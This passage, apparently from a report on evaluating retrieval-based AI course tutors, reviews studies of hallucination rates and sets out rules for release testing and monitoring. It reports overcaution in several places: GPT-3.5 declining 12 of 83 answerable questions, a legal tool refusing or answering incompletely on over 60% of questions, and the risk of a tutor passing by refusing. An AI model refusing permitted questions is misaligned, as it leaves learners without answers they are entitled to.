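Another way to handle gaps is to decide before searching whether to refuse a question. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, had GPT-3.5 sort 109 questions into those that a chatbot should answer, those it should answer with a caution and those it should decline. The model declined all 26 questions that it should have declined, but it also declined 12 of the other 83.

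The perfect score on refusals is less impressive than it looks because GPT-3.5 had also written the questions and proposed their first labels, which the researchers then reviewed. The score therefore partly measures the model's agreement with its own labels. This approach can catch requests for a diagnosis, but it is poorly suited to questions about figures missing from the manual, because the wording of a question like "What is OSHA's 15-minute limit for silica?" doesn't show whether the manual contains the answer.

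### Mixed results on the benefit of retrieval

*Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for retrieval. The researchers tested several models on 100 simulated requests for advice about iodine-based contrast agents, which make blood vessels and organs easier to see on CT scans. Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough for a hospital to run itself, hallucinated in eight cases. When it could search 66 short passages based on guidelines and hospital protocols, it hallucinated in none. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, for example, it suggested a total dose of 5–10 mL without retrieval, but 22.5–30 mL, based on the child's weight, with retrieval.

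Finding no hallucinations in 100 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. A bigger problem is that GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't hallucinate either, even without retrieval, and the radiologist who marked the answers ranked all three above Llama with retrieval. The test shows that retrieval can help a weak model, but the cases may have been too easy to show whether it helps a stronger one. Wada and colleagues similarly suggest that the three cloud models didn't hallucinate because of the controlled conditions.

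Their definition of hallucination also differs from that of an invented detail. It covers clinically wrong statements that could change a patient's treatment, and includes the omission of a reason not to use the contrast agent, but it excludes harmless inventions.

Retrieval seems to have helped little in a test on preventing infective endocarditis, a dangerous heart infection that can follow dental work. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, gave ten models passages from an American guideline and asked them 28 true-or-false questions about it. An earlier study had tested three of these models without retrieval. GPT-4o scored 78.6% in both studies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with the passages.

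Neither fall in accuracy was statistically significant. When the researchers added "You are an experienced dentist" to the prompt, Gemini did slightly better with retrieval than without it, though Claude still did slightly worse. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the test as evidence that retrieval isn't always beneficial, but say only that it reduced the accuracy of two models.

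The scoring also makes the result hard to apply to a tutor, because Rewthamrongsris and colleagues marked every refusal as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from guessing. Frequent refusals could explain this, although the paper doesn't report how many there were. If the search fails to find the relevant passage, a curriculum-bound tutor is right to refuse, but this scoring would count the refusal as an error.

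The search may well have failed fairly often. The guideline puts its most important information, such as which antibiotics to use, mainly in tables, and the researchers split the text into pieces of about 1,000 characters. They suggest that the tables may have made retrieval harder. The result may therefore reflect how the researchers prepared the document more than how well retrieval works in general.

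In a small pilot in the same paper, five final-year dental students answered the questions alone and then, at least a month later, with help from DeepSeek Reasoner, the most accurate model when tested without the dentist prompt. Four of the five scored lower with help, and all five took longer. A good score for the model therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for the learner, though five students are too few to support a general conclusion.

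Newer models can still benefit from retrieval. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* describes a system that breaks a question into possible diagnoses and searches for evidence on each. The paper reports consistent gains in accuracy across 25 models, including GPT-5. However, higher accuracy on questions with known answers does not show how a model behaves when the source lacks the answer.

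### Claims of "hallucination-free" answers

Some developers describe their products as free of hallucinations. LexisNexis, a legal information company, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research assistant, Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters, a competitor, with over 200 legal questions. They registered their plan in advance and checked the answers by hand.

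The three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. In one case, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. All three products did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, so retrieval helped, but far less than the advertising implied.

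Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on roughly 17% of questions, but the two tools again differed greatly in how often they gave complete responses. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses, such as refusals and answers without proper citations, to over 60%. Among complete responses, about 21% from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with over 40% from Ask Practical Law AI.

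The LexisNexis slogan might be true if read narrowly, since it refers to linked citations and not to answers. A link can work even when the answer misdescribes the case, a problem that CourseChat's citations also had. The rates are two years old, and the products may have improved since then. A buyer who sees a similar slogan today should still ask what the company counts as a hallucination and how many questions it tested.

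The same questions apply to the "hallucination-free" Moodle tutor from Ostrowska and colleagues. A judge model gave it faithfulness scores as high as 0.98, for humanities subjects. Eighteen people, mostly students, also tried the tutor and rated its resistance to hallucinations at 4.44 out of 5 on average. The researchers treat this rating as confirmation that the tutor kept to the teachers' materials.

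Neither result supports the claim. Even if the judge made no mistakes, a score of 0.98 would leave two claims in every 100 without support. The users' ratings are even weaker evidence, as the survey of students who used LEA showed. The paper reports no test with questions whose answers were known to be absent. It also lists systems that are "fully free from hallucination" as a subject for future research, which is hard to reconcile with how it describes the present one.

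Teachers must approve the tutor's quizzes and study guides before students see them, which is a strong safeguard, but its chat answers go straight to the student. No test could show that those answers are free of hallucinations, because even 3,000 answers without an error would only show that the error rate was probably below 0.1%. A claim such as "no inventions in 300 answers to questions outside the manual" would be much more useful to a school than a claim that the tutor never hallucinates, though less impressive as advertising.

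### A course tutor in daily use

The best recent evidence on a course tutor in ordinary use comes from Georgia Tech. Xie, Chen and colleagues introduced an AI tutor in two engineering courses there in autumn 2025 and described it in *Leveraging RAG-Enhanced Large Language Models for Engineering Education* (2026). The tutor used material retrieved from the courses to answer questions, guide students through homework and comment on their solutions. Over the semester, 116 students had 27,242 question-and-reply exchanges with it.

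The researchers checked 260 of these exchanges by hand, and 15 (5.8%) failed on factual accuracy. If this rate held throughout the semester, nearly 1,600 replies contained a factual error. The Wilson interval is 3.5% to 9.3%, but the uncertainty is greater than that because the team sampled whole conversations, and one misunderstanding can cause errors in several replies in a row.

The sample's great strength is that it uses real questions, so the team didn't have to guess what students would ask. But the answers were marked against the homework problem and general engineering knowledge, so a correct formula that appeared nowhere in the course would pass. The 5.8% therefore measures errors rather than invention. Some of the errors were probably arithmetic mistakes, since Xie and colleagues attribute the factual failures mainly to language models' difficulty with checking numbers and specialist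 facts. They plan to add software that does the calculations.

They also state that gaps in the course material are associated with a higher risk of hallucination, but give no figures for this. The sample doesn't separate questions the material answered from those it didn't, so it can't show whether this tutor would do better or worse than the one in the Spanish vocational course, which invented an answer to one of eight questions outside its corpus.

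### General grounding benchmarks

Builders often choose a model from public leaderboards, some of which measure grounding. Vectara's hallucination leaderboard tests whether models add unsupported statements when they summarise a document. FACTS Grounding tests whether they keep to a supplied document, often a long one, when they write a detailed response to a request. Both use automatic marking, so they can cover many models and thousands of responses.

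Automatic marking is least reliable where the best models are likely to differ. Yuan and colleagues cite FaithBench, a collection of difficult summaries on which even the best automatic detectors did little better than chance at spotting borderline hallucinations. They also describe FaithJudge, a later project that tries to improve detection by giving a judge model human-annotated examples. A one-percentage-point gap between two models near the top of a leaderboard may therefore reflect errors in the marking as much as differences between the models.

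These benchmarks also leave out failed searches and questions that the document can't answer, two of the most likely causes of error in a tutor. The model receives the right document and only has to summarize it, so it has little reason to abstain. A high score is a good reason to shortlist a model, since it suggests that the model is less likely to distort the passage it receives. But it is weak evidence of what the model will do when a student asks about the British silica limit and the search returns a passage on the American one.

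### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Study | Source | Questions | Unit | Marking | Result with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishisako and colleagues | Official cancer website | 31 covered, 31 not covered | Answer | One reviewer, with a second for unclear cases | Hallucinations in 0 of 22 (GPT-4) and 2 of 30 (GPT-3.5) |
| Donner and colleagues | Hospital's document on hip replacement | 52 from patients | Answer | Physicians | Hallucinations in 5 of 52 |
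| Zhang and colleagues | Heart failure website | 83 to answer, 26 to decline | Question | Reviewed labels | All 26 declined, and 12 of the 83 |
| Wada and colleagues | 66 passages on contrast agents | 100 simulated requests | Answer | One radiologist | Hallucinations in 0 of 100 |
| Rewthamrongsris and colleagues | One clinical guideline | 28 true-or-false | Question, in five runs | Answer key, with refusals wrong | 42.1% to 83.6% correct |
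| Magesh and colleagues | Commercial legal databases | Over 200 legal questions | Question | By hand | Hallucinations on 17% to 33% |
| Ostrowska and colleagues | Teachers' materials | Number not stated | Claim | Judge model | 2% to 3% of claims unsupported at the best settings |
| Xie and colleagues | Materials for two engineering courses | 260 real exchanges | Exchange | By hand | Factual errors in 15 of 260 |

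It would be a mistake to conclude from this table that the contrast-agent system is the safest and the legal tools are the worst. The cancer study shows how much a rate can vary even for a single system. GPT-4 with Google gave eight answers with hallucinations. Depending on which questions one includes and whether refusals count, its rate is anywhere from 6% to 38%:

| What the rate covers | Calculation | Rate |
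|---|---|---|
| Questions that CIS covers | 2 of 31 | 6% |
| All questions | 8 of 62 | 13% |
| Questions that CIS doesn't cover | 6 of 31 | 19% |
| All answers | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| Answers to questions that CIS doesn't cover | 6 of 16 | 38% |

That range is wider than the gap between most of the studies. The studies also define errors differently. If a tutor with only the American silica manual stated the correct British limit, the markers in the cancer, contrast-agent and Georgia Tech studies would probably pass the answer because it is true. The judge model for the Moodle tutor should fail it because the retrieved text doesn't support it. For the legal tools, the result would depend on whether the answer cited a source for the figure.

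Comparisons within a single study are more reliable if every version answers the same questions and the same people mark the results. The cancer, contrast-agent and Shanghai prescription studies meet both conditions. The hip-replacement study doesn't, because each group of patients asked its own questions. Even a fair comparison can't show which version is best at abstaining if the source contains the answer to every question, as it did in the manufacturing study. A school choosing between two tutors will therefore learn more from testing both with its own questions than from comparing their published rates.

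## Deciding on release and testing again after changes

A course team should write down its acceptance rule before testing the tutor, because a team that sees the results first can usually find a reason to release it. The rule needs a maximum invention rate, a stricter maximum for invented details that could injure someone, and a minimum answer rate so that the tutor can't pass by refusing to answer.

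Each ceiling should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval. One invention in 100 answers is an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could be over 5%. Using the upper end also removes any reason to keep the test short, because a short test has a wider interval and is harder to pass.

To choose a ceiling, the team can work out how often an error would reach a learner. If learners ask 20 questions a week about exposure limits, an error rate of 1% means about one invented limit every five weeks. If that is too often, exact lookup is a better remedy than a larger test.

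### A tutor that passes on average

Suppose an Australian course teaches the exposure limits that took effect on 1 December 2026. Its test has 600 questions, each about a different fact. Half are about exposure limits, and the approved material answers 300 of the 600. The team uses the Wilson interval, or the rule of three if it finds no inventions, and works out beforehand what each part of the release rule allows.

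| Measure | Rule | What it allows | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an invention, all questions | Upper end no higher than 3% | At most 9 of 600 | 6 (1.0%, upper end 2.2%) | Pass |
| Answers with an invention, exposure limits | Upper end no higher than 1% | 0 of 300 | 5 (1.7%, upper end 3.8%) | Fail |
| Answerable questions that the tutor answers | Lower end at least 90% | At least 281 of 300 | 285 (95%, lower end 92%) | Pass |

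Three of the five wrong limits, such as 50 ppm for toluene instead of 20, came from the old list. The other two were 15-minute limits for substances that have none. The markers gave all five the most serious grade.

The team should not release this version. It could have the tutor retrieve the limits by exact lookup, or decline such questions and link to the official list, and then test the new version on fresh questions. It should not raise the ceiling or keep testing until a run comes out clean. A tutor that invents something in 1% of its answers has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300 questions, but about a 14% chance of at least one clean run in three.

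Allowing no inventions can also fail a good tutor. One with a true rate of 0.2% would fail nearly half the time. If the team plans for 565 questions about limits and allows one invention, the upper end of the Wilson interval still stays within 1%, and that tutor's chance of passing rises from 55% to about 69%. (The earlier figure of 475 questions rests on a less strict, one-sided limit.)

### Which changes call for a new test

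A test result applies only to the version that the team tested.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to check in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model fills gaps that the old one left alone | The removal and altered-figure tests |
| Prompt | A stricter instruction causes needless refusals, or a looser one invites guesses | Inventions and needless abstentions together |
| Search settings | The right passage drops out, or similar ones distract the model | Figures from tables and near-identical limits |
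| Corpus edition | An old passage stays in the search index | Every changed figure, with the old value listed as a wrong answer |

The model can also change without the builder's knowledge if the tutor uses a model name that always points to the provider's newest version. The builder should specify an exact version where the provider allows it.

A change needs testing even if it looks like an improvement. *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes software for comparing set-ups of a retrieval system. In one case, an expert expected a large embedding model and a large reranker to do best on questions about news articles. Together they scored 55%, while much smaller versions of both scored 59%. The large embedding model had retrieved more passages that were similar to the question but unhelpful, and the large reranker sometimes ranked them above the evidence.

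An unchanged average can also hide a change in how the system fails. In another case, the expert varied how much text neighbouring passages shared, and accuracy barely changed. But with no shared text, the search found the evidence more often but also more often ranked it too low to reach the model. The remedy is better ranking, which the expert could not have identified from the average score alone.

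To catch such changes, the team should keep a regression set, a fixed group of questions that it reruns after every change. It should include every question the tutor has ever failed and some of those it has passed. If a dangerous error returns, the team should not release the change. When the corpus changes, the team also has to update the reference answers, or the tutor will fail for giving the new limit.

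The team needs fresh questions to measure the invention rate for a release decision, because it has already adjusted the tutor to pass the regression set. The fresh questions can join the regression set afterwards. Writing hundreds of them for each small change is impractical, so the team can run the regression set after every change and group minor changes into one full test with fresh questions. A new model or a new edition of the limits should have its own full test.

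### Sampling real conversations

After release, the team should regularly mark a random sample of real answers against the corpus. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 35 chatbots that educators had configured and shared, mostly with students. A judge model, calibrated against human marking, checked 900 conversations for 29 kinds of fault. It found incorrect content in 10.1% of conversations and a skipped step that the chatbot's instructions required in 53.8%. The 10.1% is a share of conversations and covers errors of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots invented something.

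In the same study, five of the chatbots accounted for 56% of the conversations, and use peaked at the start of terms. The educators' own trial conversations lasted a median of 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 for the intended users. A team should therefore sample each course separately, spread the sample over the term and leave out its own trials. Markers should read each sampled conversation for context but mark only one randomly chosen answer, because errors in the same conversation are often related.

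Small samples often miss rare errors. If 1% of answers contain an invention, a monthly sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one. Software can also flag answers for review, such as those with a figure that matches no record, but the team should count these separately from the random sample.

Learners need a button for reporting doubtful answers. It should save the conversation, the retrieved passages and the versions of the model, prompt and corpus. These reports help find faults but don't measure how common they are. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), participants used a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and made errors the researchers had planted. Most struggled to detect the errors, even with reading materials and internet access. A month without reports is therefore little evidence that the tutor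 was accurate.

### Tracing a fault to its cause

An overall score doesn't show whether the search failed to find the right text or the model misread it, as *RAG-X* (2026) points out about medical systems. For each serious error, the builder can check the parts in order:

1. Look up the answer in the approved material and the search index. If the text is wrong, out of date or contradictory, the fault is in the corpus.
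2. If the text is right, check the log to see whether the necessary passage reached the model. If it didn't, the fault is in the search or in how the builder split the document.
3. If the passage did reach the model, or if the tutor should have abstained, run the same question and passages with a clearer instruction. If the error disappears, the instruction was at fault.
4. If the error remains, the model is misreading the passages or answering from memory. The tutor needs a stronger check, exact lookup or a different model.

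The builder should repeat each run several times, because a single correct answer may be luck. Tian and colleagues' software follows a similar order, but it lets a search pass if it found 70% of the evidence sentences. That is too lenient for exposure limits, where a missing sentence may be the one that gives the averaging time.

Errors early in the process often cause later ones. In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, someone asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer called it only "the country", so the search missed the passage and the model gave a vague reply about geography and climate, which a new model would not have fixed. In another example, irrelevant passages that mentioned New York led the model to answer that a company traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The builder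 can test whether passages caused an error by removing them and running the question again.

In the Australian example, the log might show that the toluene answer came from a copy of the old list left in the index. Deleting that copy could fix all three outdated limits. For the two invented 15-minute limits, the search had found the right entries, but their 15-minute cells were blank. A clearer instruction might be enough to fix these, but stating in the material that no such limit exists would be safer.

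### What AIHA and the Department for Education ask

AIHA's 2025 guidance asks occupational health professionals to:

- use AI with human expertise and not in place of it;
- disclose its use to everyone concerned;
- follow existing laws, including those on privacy;
- make sure that the material behind it is transparent and fit for use;
- judge how likely and how serious a wrong output would be;
- keep evaluating the tool while it is in use.

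One of its examples is a chatbot that advises employees on handling chemicals safely. AIHA says the company should fine-tune it (train it further) only on the latest safety data sheets. A company that uses retrieval would instead keep only the latest sheets in the search index. AIHA also holds practitioners responsible for whatever they communicate, and warns that "The AI did it" will never be an acceptable excuse. A hygienist who approves a tutor's limits therefore can't blame the supplier if one is wrong. The guidance sets no maximum error rate, so the professional has to decide what rate is tolerable.

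The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, applies to products for schools and colleges in England. Several of its expectations relate to accuracy. Products should "consistently perform as intended" and should not express unjustified confidence, and those for learners should record prompts and responses. Suppliers should test new versions and models for safety before release, support their claims with evidence, and provide a formal complaints procedure.

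These standards also set no limit on factual errors or inventions. Much of the document concerns harmful content, privacy and children's wellbeing, so a supplier's statement that its tutor complies does not show that the tutor rarely invents information. A school can use the standards to ask the supplier for that evidence, including the test questions, the counts and the version tested.

### Whether learners benefit

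A tutor can pass every part of the acceptance rule without helping anyone learn. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, studied erroneous feedback in mathematics tutoring. Students rated the feedback as less useful when more of it was hallucinated, but their learning gains did not show the same decline. A team therefore has to measure accuracy and learning separately. Invented exposure limits can still do harm, since a learner may act on one at work.

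The University of Maryland ran a large trial of a course tutor in autumn 2025. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, report on 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Half of the instructors were randomly assigned to add the tutor to their classes. It ran on GPT-4o and retrieved material that the instructors had chosen. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence was weaker. The trial did not test how often the tutor invented details, so it can't show whether wrong answers contributed. The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does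 it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and argues that such low use would normally produce no measurable effect. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one.

Other randomised trials have found benefits. *One Click Away* (2026) describes one in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where the tutor Khanmigo coached students in mathematics rather than simply giving answers. Assignment to the tutor raised achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) describes a trial with 334 university students preparing for an exam, in which access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations.

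These trials differ in the students, the subject, the length of use and how the tutor responded, so they don't show which difference matters most. To know whether its own tutor helps, a school has to compare learners who have it with similar learners who don't, preferably on an exam that both groups take without it.
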